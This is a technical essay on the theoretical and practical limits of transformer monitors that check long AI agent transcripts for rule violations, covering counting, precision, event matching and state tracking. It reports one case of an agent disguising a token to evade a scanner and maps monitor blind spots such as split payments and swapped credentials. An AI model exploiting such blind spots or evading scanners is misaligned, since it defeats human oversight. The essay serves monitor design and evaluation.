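# What transformer monitors can and cannot verify about long agent transcripts

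## What a monitor reads, and the kinds of rule it has to check

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It runs commands, edits files, sends messages or makes payments, then uses the results to choose its next action, often for hundreds of steps. The software around the agent records its messages, tool calls and tool results in order, and this record is called the transcript. People can read only a small fraction of these transcripts, so companies use a monitor, which is a model or program that reads an agent's transcript and flags rule violations. The practice is spreading. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company monitors all outside use of the model that involves tools.

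Most monitors, like the agents they check, are language models, and essentially all language models use one neural network design, the transformer. How reliably a transformer can check a transcript depends a good deal on the rule. A monitor can spot a database deletion in a single command, but it has to add up the agent's spending to tell whether the agent went over budget.

### The transcript

*AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of 635,886 coding-agent sessions on GitHub, gives a good idea of what a full transcript contains. Each log starts with the task prompt and includes the agent's reasoning text, every tool call (the request and the result) and the number of tokens used at each step. (A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, usually a short word or part of a longer one.) Other logs contain less. *TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, collected the logs of 43 developers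 who used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both products encrypt the reasoning text, so an outside monitor can read only the messages, tool calls and results, while the model's developer can also read the reasoning.

Most sessions are short. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analyzed 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from one week of June 2026. The median session had 15 model calls and 13 tool calls and lasted about four minutes, though one in ten had more than 100 model calls. Sessions in the Claude Code and Codex logs had more tool calls, with a median of 25 and a 99th percentile of 1,438.

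According to SyFI's *TraceLab* page, which answers queries about the same logs, Claude reread a history of about 126,000 tokens at the median step. The history exceeded 467,000 tokens at one step in ten and 918,000 at one in a hundred. Long sessions contribute more steps, so these per-step figures overstate the length of a typical session. Some agents now run for much longer than these sessions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes work that unfolds over hours, days or even weeks.

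When the history nears the model's limit, the agent's software replaces it with a summary and starts accumulating again, which is called compaction. Liu and colleagues found compaction in only 7.8% of sessions, but it affected 44% of all tokens. A log that keeps the original events can therefore be longer than anything the agent read at one time. If the monitor receives the summary instead, it may lose the events that matter, such as one failed login among many.

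### What the monitor returns

Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, define a monitor as a language model together with a prompt. Their monitor reads user messages, tool calls and tool outputs, writes some reasoning, and then gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100, and its prompt defines 100 as certainty that the agent did something unacceptable, 0 as certainty that it did not, and 50 as having no idea. Other monitors answer only yes or no. When a monitor gives a score, the operator picks a threshold, and every transcript that scores above it is flagged.

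The monitor's performance is measured by its detection rate, the share of violating transcripts it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of clean transcripts it flags. Lowering the flagging threshold raises both rates.

Because violations are rare, the false positive rate often decides whether a monitor is useful. If one session in 100,000 during the Copilot week contained a serious violation, there would be 135 such sessions. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would produce about 120 genuine flags and about 135,000 false ones, more than any review team could work through. Storf and colleagues make the same argument and tune their monitors for detection at low false positive rates.

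Measuring detection also requires transcripts with known violations, and real ones are scarce. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic build synthetic attack transcripts and check whether their monitors flag them. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the flagged transcripts pass later filters and reach a person. The two rates can differ greatly when review has many stages, so a high detection rate at one stage doesn't guarantee that a person will see the violation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists five stages: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

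### Six kinds of check

Rules differ in what a reader has to do with the transcript to apply them.

| What the check takes | Example of a rule | What the monitor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one action | The agent must not upload private keys | Find the command that uploads a key |
| Counting | The agent may send at most 20 emails per task | Count the emails |
| Adding | The agent may pay one supplier at most $9,000 per task | Add up the payments |
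| Comparing pairs of events | The agent must not pay an invoice twice | Match each payment's invoice number against all the others |
| Following a chain of references | Customer data must not leave the company | Trace an uploaded archive back through copies and renamings to the customer file |
| Tracking state | The agent may write only while logged in | Work out from earlier events whether the agent was logged in |

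Uploading a key is a local violation, visible in one action or a short stretch of the transcript. Sending too many emails or spending too much is an aggregate violation, visible only when the reader counts or adds up events from across the transcript. Breaking any of the other three rules is a state-dependent violation, because whether an action is allowed depends on how earlier events changed the system, as when an agent pays an invoice it has already paid.

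State-dependent violations differ in how much of the history affects the verdict. Two events are enough to show a double payment, but the monitor does not know beforehand which two, and a session with 1,438 tool calls contains about a million pairs. For a chain of references, the monitor has to follow each link in turn. In state tracking, the monitor works out a system's current state from its starting state and the sequence of updates, so almost any earlier event may matter.

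The category also depends on what the transcript records. OpenAI describes an agent whose authentication token had set off a scanner. The agent split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and reassembled them when the program ran, so that the whole token never appeared. A monitor that saw only the commands would have to follow both fragments to where they are joined. But the agent also stated, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner, so a monitor that has that text in its input needs to find only one passage.

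Two examples will recur. One is a login protocol with these rules:

- The agent may read at any time.
- It may write only while logged in.
- Three failed logins lock the account for good, and any later attempt to log in or write is a violation.
- Logging out resets the failures to zero.

Every failed login produces the same error message, so no message in the transcript shows that the account has locked. The account is always in one of five states: logged in, locked, or logged out with zero, one or two failures. If an agent logs in, logs out, fails to log in three times and then tries again, the last attempt is a violation because the account is locked. If it instead fails twice, logs in, logs out, fails once and tries again, the last attempt is allowed because only one failure has occurred since the logout. Before the final attempt, both transcripts contain one successful login, one logout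 and three failures, so a monitor needs the order of these events, not just their counts, to tell the two cases apart.

The other example is the spending limit. The agent may pay a supplier at most $9,000 per task without a person's approval. It owes $9,300 and sends three payments of $3,100, hundreds of steps apart. Any two of them total $6,200, well under the limit, but all three together exceed it. The monitor can add the payments in any order, but it needs the exact amounts. If it rounds each payment to $3,000, it gets a total of $9,000, which the rule permits.

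### Flagging and verifying

A monitor that only flags transcripts has a fairly easy task. It needs to score violating transcripts higher than nearly all clean ones, and it can do so for reasons that have little to do with the rule. For example, it may well flag three similar payments to one supplier because they look odd, without adding them up. It would then probably also flag three payments of $3,000, which break no rule.

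To verify the spending limit, the monitor has to return the right verdict in every case the rule covers, including those with no violation. "No violation" then means that the total stayed within the limit, which is a much stronger claim than that nothing seemed suspicious. A score of 50 out of 100 is a reasonable output for a monitor that flags, but a failure for one that is supposed to verify.

Storf and colleagues gave some agents a secret harmful task and, for their test data, had to verify which of them had carried it out. They did not leave this judgment to a language model. When the task was to sabotage a monitoring function, for example, they ran the function afterwards and checked what it did. A monitor that has only the transcript cannot run such checks, so it can verify only what the transcript records.

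### The transformer

Most of the theory about what monitors can verify depends on a few features of the transformer, which *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes formally.

A transformer converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position in the text. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, followed by a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

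In the attention step, the model computes a score sᵢⱼ for how relevant position j is to position i. It converts the scores into weights that lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Position i then receives the weighted average Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a vector computed from position j. If one score is much larger than the rest, the average is close to a copy of one vector, which is how attention can pick out a single action in a long transcript. If all the scores are equal, the result is a plain average over the whole text, which is useful for counting. Each layer has several of these attention heads running in parallel. In models that generate text, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

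The network has a fixed number of layers, so a transcript of a million tokens gives it more positions to process in parallel than a transcript of a thousand, but no more sequential steps.

The hardware also limits precision, because it stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Suppose a head averages over 100,000 positions, counting each failed login as 1. Three failures give an average of 0.00003 and two give 0.00002, and the gap narrows as the transcript grows. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that a transformer with a constant number of bits cannot spread its attention evenly over ever longer inputs. Theorists therefore usually let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

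After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to produce one token. To write more, it appends that token to the input and runs the layers again. A monitor whose first token is its verdict works in a single pass, running its fixed number of layers once over the input. A monitor that reasons in writing first runs the layers again for every token it writes.

### Three separate questions

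Whether a transformer can verify a rule involves three separate questions, and people often argue about one with evidence about another. The first, expressivity, is whether any transformer has a setting of its weights that gives the right verdict every time. The second is whether training will find such a setting, which includes length generalization, meaning that the model stays correct on inputs longer than any seen in training. The third is whether the models that companies deploy now do the check.

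Even when a transformer can express a rule, there is little assurance that it will learn the rule in training. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares the predictions of seven theories with the performance of small transformers trained for the study and of large pretrained models. Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy. Theories usually class a task as easy because someone has constructed suitable weights by hand, or merely because no known limit rules the task out. The small transformers could not fit even the training data for parity (deciding whether an event occurs an odd or even number of times). Altabaa and colleagues interpret this as a sign of trouble in training rather than a limit on what the weights can express.

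*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) describes a starker gap between what a transformer can compute and what it can learn. With hand-set weights and room to write intermediate text, a transformer can simulate any computer program. But Kraus and colleagues have proved, under standard assumptions about the input, that the class of tasks it can learn to do at every length is far smaller.

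A proof that transformers cannot check a rule is a better guide to trained monitors than a proof that they can, since training cannot find weights that do not exist. But an impossibility proof usually concerns exact correctness on inputs of every length. A deployed monitor could still be right about nearly all the transcripts it receives, which have bounded length and may seldom contain the worst case. The result also depends on the proof's assumptions. Some theories assume that each attention head can select only one position, and they predict that transformers cannot decide whether most symbols in a string are ones. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers that do this, even on longer strings.

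Testing deployed models is the only way to learn how they perform, but the results apply only to models and transcript lengths close to those tested. A failure may come from the prompt or the training data, and improving either might fix it. A monitor that succeeds on short transcripts may fail on longer ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two were near-perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict the drop.

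## Counting and adding in a single pass

A transformer can check a limit such as 20 emails per task with a simple computation, because attention takes averages, and a count can be recovered from an average over the whole transcript. The check gets harder when the counts are large or the rule needs a separate count for every supplier, and much harder when the monitor has to match events with one another.

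### How attention counts

Suppose the early layers have marked one token in every sent email. An attention head in the next layer gives all n positions the same score, so each gets a weight of 1/n. The head reads a value of 1 at each marked token and 0 everywhere else. If the agent sent k emails, the weighted average is k/n.

The head computes a share, which is enough to check some rules. For example, to check whether more than half of the agent's emails went outside the company, the head can read +1 at each external email and −1 at each internal one. The small network after the attention step then checks whether the average is positive. This test works for transcripts of any length.

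An exact limit on the number of marked tokens is harder to check. Twenty marked tokens are 2% of a 1,000-token transcript and 0.02% of a 100,000-token one, so no fixed cutoff on the fraction k/n works at every length, and the model needs some measure of length. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, make the same point by repeating a sequence, which doubles every count but leaves every average unchanged.

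*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) uses a marker that occurs exactly once, at the end of the text. In a text of n symbols, the marker's share is 1/n, so the network can test whether a symbol's count k exceeds 20 by checking whether k/n − 20/n is positive. The method extends to any combination of polynomial inequalities in the counts, with at most as many attention layers as the polynomial's degree, but it cannot decide whether a count is odd or even. Small transformers that Sälzer and colleagues trained on five inequalities of this kind reached about 99% accuracy on strings of up to 500 symbols.

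Some heads in language models work in much this way. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) identifies some in GPT-2 small, as early as the first layer, and describes how the token that opens every text can serve as the reference. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) finds that the outputs of several heads add up to a model's running count of characters.

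### What rounding does to a count

Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. According to *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), it stores 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the digits, which gives 8 significant bits with the implied leading 1. The exponent lets the format represent very small numbers. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calculates that an attention weight of 1/N stays within the format's normal range up to N = 2¹²⁶ positions. The averages for three and two failed logins in 100,000 tokens, 0.00003 and 0.00002, are therefore easy to tell apart, provided the model doesn't add them to a much larger number.

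Counts become harder to tell apart as they grow, however long the transcript is. A count of k in a transcript of n tokens gives the share k/n. The next count gives (k+1)/n, which is larger by a factor of 1 + 1/k, so telling the two apart takes a relative precision of about 1/k. That is 5% at k = 20 and 0.4% at k = 256, which is as fine as 8 significant bits can resolve. In a transcript of 65,536 tokens, 256/n and 257/n round to the same number at that precision. At other lengths, the first such collision can happen at a smaller count, though not below 128.

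How high the model can count also depends on which number it uses. Suppose a head attends only to the emails and the opening token. The opening token's weight is 1/(k+1), which works as well as k/n. But the emails' combined weight is k/(k+1), and its neighboring values differ by only about 1/k², so 8 bits can't distinguish them beyond about k = 16. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) reported a result that may have a similar cause. It compared the vectors that the open model Gemma 7B produced at the last position of two strings of ones, one a digit longer than the other. By about 50 digits, the difference was close to rounding error. The share of ones in such a string is 1 at any length, so the model has to get the count from somewhere else. When the digits varied, the vectors remained distinguishable at greater lengths.

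*AMLA* (2025), a paper on making attention faster, explains that AI chips typically take bfloat16 inputs but add them up in 32-bit precision. That gives 24 significant bits, enough to count to about 16 million. With only bfloat16's 8 significant bits, a running total of ones would stop at 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. The software usually rounds the final result back to bfloat16, however, so totals of 256 and 257 both end up as 256.

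A model can avoid this problem by subtracting the limit before the rounding. If the opening token has the value −300 and each email has the value 1, the head's average is (k − 300)/n, which is positive only when the agent sent more than 300 emails. The chip computes this average in 32 bits, and rounding the result does not change its sign. So 8-bit storage need not prevent an exact check against one known limit, but it is still a problem when a later layer needs the count itself.

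This depends on software that keeps the intermediate steps in 32 bits, and some software doesn't. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* compared an implementation that does with one that rounds the intermediate steps. In bfloat16, the two had different most likely next tokens on 8% of prompts.

Theorists sometimes assume that the model rounds to a fixed set of numbers after every operation, which reverses the order of difficulty. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) restates a theorem that such transformers can compute exactly what can be defined in a simple logic whose only statement about time is that something held at an earlier point. This logic can still express a limit of 20 by describing an email with an earlier email before it, another before that, and so on, but it cannot express "more than half".

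Current models miscount well before rounding becomes the limit. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open models could count records scattered through a long text without written reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, certain heads at the answer position spread their attention over most of the records. Disabling them changed the count by 54.5% on average, compared with 4% for randomly chosen heads, so the model seems to count by broad averaging. But the vectors it averages are noisy. A simple classifier applied to the vector at a record could recover the number of earlier records only 46% of the time. Neighboring counts also became harder to separate as the number of records grew, and median accuracy across 12 groups of models had already fallen to 30% at ten records. At ten, neighboring counts differ by about 10%, roughly 25 times the smallest difference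 bfloat16 can resolve.

### A separate count for each tool or supplier

To check a rule that no tool may run more than 20 times, a monitor must count the runs of each tool. Yehudai and colleagues relate the difficulty of such counting to three quantities: the input length n, the number m of different items that can occur in the input, and the embedding dimension d, which is the number of entries in the vector at each position.

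If the number of coordinates d is at least the number of tools m, one layer with one head is enough. Each tool gets its own coordinate, and uniform attention returns a vector of every tool's share. A model with thousands of coordinates can therefore handle an agent with 50 tools.

Suppliers or email recipients can easily outnumber the coordinates, and then their vectors have to overlap. If all vectors have length 1 and m is at least 2d, some pair overlaps by at least 1/√(2d − 1). With d = 512, this overlap is about 0.03, so 1,000 payments to one supplier can shift another supplier's count by about 31. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the worst-case error of this method grows at least as fast as √n.

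The paper also describes a method that needs far fewer coordinates, roughly the logarithm of m. The head attends only to payments to the relevant supplier. If there are c of them, each gets a weight of about 1/c, and the network after the attention step converts 1/c into c. To do this exactly for every count up to n, a network with one hidden layer needs a width proportional to n, which is impractical for long transcripts. But a monitor with a fixed limit can skip the conversion. To test whether c exceeds 20, it only has to check whether 1/c is below 1/20.5.

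A rule about every supplier, rather than one named supplier, depends on the largest count. Yehudai and colleagues prove that for a single layer with h heads and p bits per number to compute this count, d·h·p must grow at least in proportion to the smaller of m and n.

The proof relates the layer to a communication problem between two people. Alice has a list of the suppliers paid in the first half of the transcript, Bob has the list for the second half, and they want to know whether the lists overlap. By a classic theorem, if there are n possible suppliers, they must exchange at least n bits in the worst case. If a single layer could tell whether any supplier was paid twice, Alice could send Bob her half of each head's weighted average, and Bob could compute the rest. Her message would take about d·h·p bits, so d·h·p can't be much smaller than n. The size of the network after the attention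 step doesn't affect this bound, because Bob runs that part himself.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) interprets this product as the number of bits one attention layer can deliver to one position. GPT-3 (2020) has 96 heads per layer, each delivering 128 numbers, which comes to 196,608 bits at 16 bits per number. The argument would begin to rule out a layer of that size only at roughly 100,000 different suppliers, but even long agent sessions have a few thousand tool calls.

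A second layer removes the obstacle. In the first layer, each payment's position counts the payments so far to the same supplier. In the second, the last position checks whether any of these counts exceeds the limit. The conversation argument fails here because the first layer stores its results at all n positions, and the second can use any of them.

For deeper models, Yehudai and colleagues prove a different kind of bound. When many items are represented in few dimensions, at least two vectors must lie close together, so the model's output must change sharply in response to small differences, which requires large weights. The required sharpness grows with m^(1/d), where m is the number of items and d is the number of dimensions. With 100,000 suppliers, this factor is about 2 at d = 16 but only 1.003 at d = 4,096, so the number of suppliers adds almost nothing to the bound for a model of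 ordinary width.

The experiments are better evidence that transformers have trouble counting. Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with 16 to 64 coordinates to count items in sequences of 50 to 200, with 16 to 512 different items. The error rose with the number of different items until the models did no better than guessing the average count. Adding coordinates, layers or heads delayed this but did not prevent it. The abstract describes a strict drop at d = m, though the results look more like a steady decline. Two layers can count with suitable weights even when d is far below m, so the deeper models probably failed because of their training, which lasted only 3,000 steps. Nobody has shown that models with thousands of coordinates fail in the same way when there are thousands of recipients.

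### Adding amounts

To add payments instead of counting them, the head reads each payment's amount where it previously read a 1. The average is S/n, where S is the total, and the network compares it with 9,000/n. For one supplier's total, the head attends only to that supplier's payments and the opening token. Earlier layers must first assemble each amount, because models split long numbers into several tokens.

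Totals need more precision than counts because they are larger. Distinguishing $9,000 from $9,001 takes 14 significant bits, and getting every total right to the cent takes 20. Near 9,000, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 64 apart, so $9,000 and $9,050 both round to 9,024. The three payments of $3,100 would still be detectable, since their total of $9,300 rounds to 9,280. Subtracting the limit before rounding helps less than it does with counts, because each $3,100 is rounded to 3,104 before it reaches the head.

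Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* that a transformer of fixed size can add any list of numbers if its number of bits of precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If the precision is constant, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. They prove the second result by showing that adding a long list is at least as hard as deciding whether most symbols in a string are ones, which transformers with these limits on precision, depth and width cannot do.

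They also trained three- and five-layer transformers to add three numbers. Accuracy stayed close to perfect with 32-bit precision, but with bfloat16 it fell sharply once the binary numbers reached 7 to 10 digits. These models wrote out the sum piece by piece, so they had more passes to work with than a monitor that must give its verdict at once.

### Matching events

Checking a limit on how many different people an agent may email requires both matching and counting. Two layers can do this with little compute. At each email, the first layer looks for an earlier email to the same person, and the second counts the emails for which the first found no match. The conversation argument applies again to a single layer, because anyone who knows the exact number of different recipients can tell whether the two halves of the transcript have a name in common.

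Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, study matching in its purest form. In their pair task, each position holds a number, and the model must output at each position whether some number in the sequence adds to it to make zero, modulo M. One head with three coordinates can do this at any length N, with precision that grows with the logarithm of M. It treats each number x as the angle 2πx/M, so that the attention score between positions i and j is proportional to

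cos(2π(xᵢ + xⱼ)/M).

The attention score reaches its maximum exactly when the two numbers match. A blank token always gets the maximum score and has the value 0, while all other tokens have the value 1. If there is no match, nearly all the attention goes to the blank token and the output is close to 0. If there is a match, about half the attention or more goes to the matching numbers, so the output is about 0.5 or more.

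With one sign flipped, the score peaks when two numbers are equal, which lets the network test for an invoice paid twice. Every payment also matches itself, so the network has to look for a second match. With 10,000 possible invoice numbers, the cosine for two adjacent ones is 0.0000002 below the maximum, so telling them apart takes about 23 bits of precision. A model needs less precision if it is wider and represents each invoice number with a random code instead of an angle. In both cases, the result is at the payment's position, and a second layer has to carry it to the verdict.

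Triples are harder for a single layer. Suppose an agent is forbidden to split an invoice into two payments, and the payments have no reference numbers, so the monitor can match them to the invoice only by amount. If the invoice is entered as a negative number, the monitor has to find three numbers that add up to zero. Sanford and colleagues prove that no single layer can do this if m·p·H ≤ cN/log log N, where m is the number of coordinates per head (not the number of items, as above), p is the number of bits, H is the number of heads and c is a constant. This holds no matter how large the networks before and after the attention step are.

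The proof uses Alice and Bob again. The first position holds 0. Alice enters i if item i is on her list, and Bob enters M − i if item i is on his. A triple therefore adds up to zero only if both lists contain the item.

More bits of precision alone would not let a small single layer match triples. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proves that one layer cannot match triples if its size grows more slowly than every power of n. According to *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026), this style of proof holds even with infinite precision. However, it limits the feedforward network, which Sanford and colleagues leave unlimited. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (2025) defines size in this proof as the largest of the number of heads, the embedding dimension and the number of feedforward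 parameters.

It is an open question whether a similar limit applies to deployed monitors, which have dozens of layers. Sanford and colleagues point out that two layers can solve the inputs used in their proof. They conjecture, but do not prove, that for triples in general the required resources grow as a power of N at any depth. Limits for several layers are hard to prove. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) reports only one known limit that needs no unproven assumptions, and it covers only decoder-only transformers, the kind that generate text.

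Triples are often easier to find in real transcripts. If the two payments are next to each other, two layers with three coordinates can find the match. The first layer adds each pair of neighboring payments, and the second compares the sums with the invoice. A third layer then carries the result to the verdict. If all three events lie within K positions of one another, one layer whose width grows with K·log N can find them.

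For each rule, the table lists the methods described above that need the least computation, assuming earlier layers have already marked the relevant tokens and read the amounts. It covers what a transformer can do with some setting of its weights, whether or not training would find those weights.

| Rule | Attention layers | Width | Significant bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most emails must stay inside the company | 1 | Fixed | Grows with the log of the number of emails, in the running total only |
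| At most 20 emails per task | 1, with a token that marks length | Fixed | About 5 |
| At most 20 calls to any one tool | 1 | At least the number of tools | About 5 |
| At most 20 payments to any one supplier | 2 | Grows with the log of the number of suppliers | About 5 |
| At most $9,000 to any one supplier | 2 | Grows with the log of the number of suppliers | 14 to the dollar, 20 to the cent |
| At most 10 different recipients | 2 | Grows with the log of the number of recipients | About 4 |
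| No invoice paid twice | 2 | 3 coordinates, or more to save precision | About 23 for 10,000 invoice numbers, fewer with more width |
| No invoice split into two adjacent payments | 3 | 3 coordinates | Grows with the log of the largest amount |
| No invoice split into two payments anywhere | Open; in 1 layer, heads × width × bits must grow almost in proportion to the number of events | Open | Open |

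## Tracking state in a single pass

Averages work well for counts and totals, which don't depend on the order of events. A few layers are still enough to check the login protocol, even though it depends on order. If a widely believed but unproved conjecture is true, no fixed number of layers is enough to track some other systems, such as five accounts that keep swapping credentials, in transcripts of every length.

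### Events as updates

Theorists treat each event as an update, a rule that gives the new state for every possible old state. A logout turns "logged in" into "logged out with no failures", and a failed login turns "one failure" into "two failures". A read leaves every state unchanged. Any two updates in a row combine into a single update. For example, two failed logins take an account from no failures to two, and lock an account that already had one failure.

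The set of all updates that a system's events can produce, together with the rule for combining them, is called a monoid. Tracking state means solving the monoid's word problem, which is to find the single update w₁w₂⋯wₙ that has the same effect as the sequence of updates w₁, w₂, …, wₙ. Applying that single update to the starting state gives the current state.

Updates can be grouped in any way as long as they stay in order. A reader can combine the first update with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, and then combine the results in pairs until one remains. For 1,024 updates this takes 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps. Much of state tracking can therefore be done in parallel, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the transcript, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

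### The limit on a fixed number of layers

Circuit complexity measures how much a fixed number of parallel steps can do. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. In the class NC1, each gate takes only two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. NC1 contains all of TC0 (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026, talk), and most theorists believe it also contains problems outside TC0.

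Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with log precision, meaning that its numbers have about log n bits for an input of length n, can solve only problems in TC0. The proof turns each layer into a circuit. An attention head multiplies vectors, exponentiates the scores, adds up to n terms and divides. *Compressed Subsequence Checking is PSPACE-complete* (2026) lists sums and products of arbitrarily many integers, and integer division, among the typical problems in TC0. The circuit can look up exponentials in a table because a number with about log n bits has only polynomially many possible values. It can handle the network after the attention step the same way. Each layer adds a constant depth, so with a fixed number of layers, the circuit's depth stays constant as the transcript gets longer, although its width grows.

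Combining n updates in pairs takes about log n rounds, so every state-tracking problem with finitely many states is in NC1. For a single pass, it matters which of these problems are also in TC0.

### A credential swapped among five accounts

Suppose an agent manages five service accounts, A to E, one of which holds an administrator credential. The log has entries such as "swapped the credentials of A and D", but it never records which account holds which credential. The agent is not allowed to run untrusted code from the account with the administrator credential, so the monitor has to determine which account that is.

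By Barrington's 1989 theorem, as stated in *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), multiplying a string of permutations of five objects is complete for NC1. This means that the problem is in NC1 and that a very simple circuit can rewrite any other NC1 problem as a case of it. If some TC0 circuit could follow the credentials at every length, TC0 would equal NC1.

The proof shows that a log of swaps can encode logical operations. Let X and Y be statements, each true or false. One rotation moves A's credential to B, B's to C and C's to A. A second rotation moves C's credential to D, D's to E and E's to C. Each rotation takes two swaps. The log contains the first rotation and its reversal only if X is true, and the second rotation and its reversal only if Y is true. The administrator credential starts in account B.

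| Step | X and Y true | Only X true | Only Y true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | B | B |
| Rotate A → B → C → A, if X | C | C | B |
| Rotate C → D → E → C, if Y | D | C | B |
| Reverse the first rotation, if X | D | B | B |
| Reverse the second rotation, if Y | C | B | B |

The credential ends in C if X and Y are both true and in B otherwise, so its location shows whether "X and Y" is true. When both are true, the four steps together make another rotation, from B to C to E and back to B, while A and D keep their own credentials. The sequence can therefore replace one of the rotations in a longer sequence, which nests one "and" inside another. A "not" takes one extra rotation at the end. A formula with d nested levels needs about 4ᵈ rotations, and since the depth of an NC1 circuit is proportional to log n, the length of the transcript log stays polynomial in n.

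The construction fails with four accounts. Two different rotations of three accounts must then share at least two accounts, and the four steps produce a pair of separate swaps, such as A with B and C with D. Nesting the construction once more cancels everything, because two such double swaps have the same effect in either order. Even if the construction starts from single swaps, the third level of nesting always cancels. A group of permutations is called soluble (or solvable) if nesting always cancels at some fixed level. The permutations of up to four objects form soluble groups, but those of five do not. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), the word problem of every fixed finite group that is not soluble is NC1-complete, so the hard cases start at five objects.

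A transformer can also track four accounts, because the group of permutations of four credentials is soluble. The credentials have 24 = 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 arrangements, and a model can find the current one with four counts that wrap around at 2, 3, 2 and 2. The first count records whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even. The amount an event adds to each later count depends on the earlier counts.

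The difficulty comes from the log as much as from the accounts. If each entry named the new holder of the administrator credential, the monitor would need only the latest entry to identify the current holder.

### Four levels of state tracking

The Krohn–Rhodes theorem (1965) shows that every finite-state system breaks down into a cascade of simple parts, each of which reads the events and the earlier parts' states. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses it to sort systems into four levels by the hardest part they need. The parts correspond to ways of changing a variable in a program.

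| Level, with the mathematical name | Code | Example from a log | Idealized transformer that covers the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write once (r-trivial) | let x = 4 | An administrator permanently revokes a key | Softmax attention, fixed precision |
| Overwrite by value (aperiodic) | x = 4, later x = 2 | The agent sets the deployment target to staging, later to production | Attention to one position per head, fixed precision |
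| Self-reference (soluble) | x = x + 5, wrapping around at a maximum | A command turns dry-run mode on if it is off, and off if it is on | Averaging hard attention, log precision |
| Swaps (general finite) | x, y = y, x | The agent swaps credentials between two of five accounts | None, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

Each level includes those above it in the table. Softmax attention is the weighted averaging that real models use. Averaging hard attention is an idealization in which a head attends only to the highest-scoring position, or averages equally over the positions that tie for the highest score.

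Li and Cotterell (2025) prove in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* that softmax transformers with a fixed number of bits can recognize exactly the systems at the write-once level, which never return to a state once they have left it. At fixed precision, an attention head can fail to answer even "has this key ever been revoked?" If the log mentions the revocation too many times, each mention's attention weight rounds to zero, and the head finds nothing. Li and Cotterell solve this with a second layer. The first layer's head still works early in the log, so it can mark the mentions that come after another mention. It marks only a bounded number before it stops working, so a head in the second layer can find them.

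Tracking a value that gets overwritten requires finding the latest write. One averaging hard attention head can do this if every write scores 1 plus a small bonus that grows with its position. For self-reference, where an update depends on the current value, the construction in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* needs eight layers per counter. For a counter that wraps around at a prime p, separate heads count how often each possible increment occurred, seven layers reduce these counts to remainders modulo p, and the last step combines the remainders. Four stacked copies of this construction would track swaps among four accounts in 32 layers.

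The wraparound keeps the number of states finite. Without it, x would be a running total like the one for the spending limit. Such a total has no largest value, so it falls outside the hierarchy, but it is still in TC0 because TC0 includes long sums.

Together with a 1992 theorem about TC0, the construction implies that if TC0 ≠ NC1, averaging hard attention with log precision can track exactly the finite-state systems in the first three rows of the table. Under the same assumption, softmax attention with log precision can't go beyond those three levels, but nobody has shown that it covers them all. The frontier models tested in the paper do well on the write-once and overwrite levels and much worse on the other two as inputs get longer.

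### Where the login protocol falls

The login protocol belongs to the overwrite level. It isn't write-once, because an account can return to a state it has left by logging out and back in.

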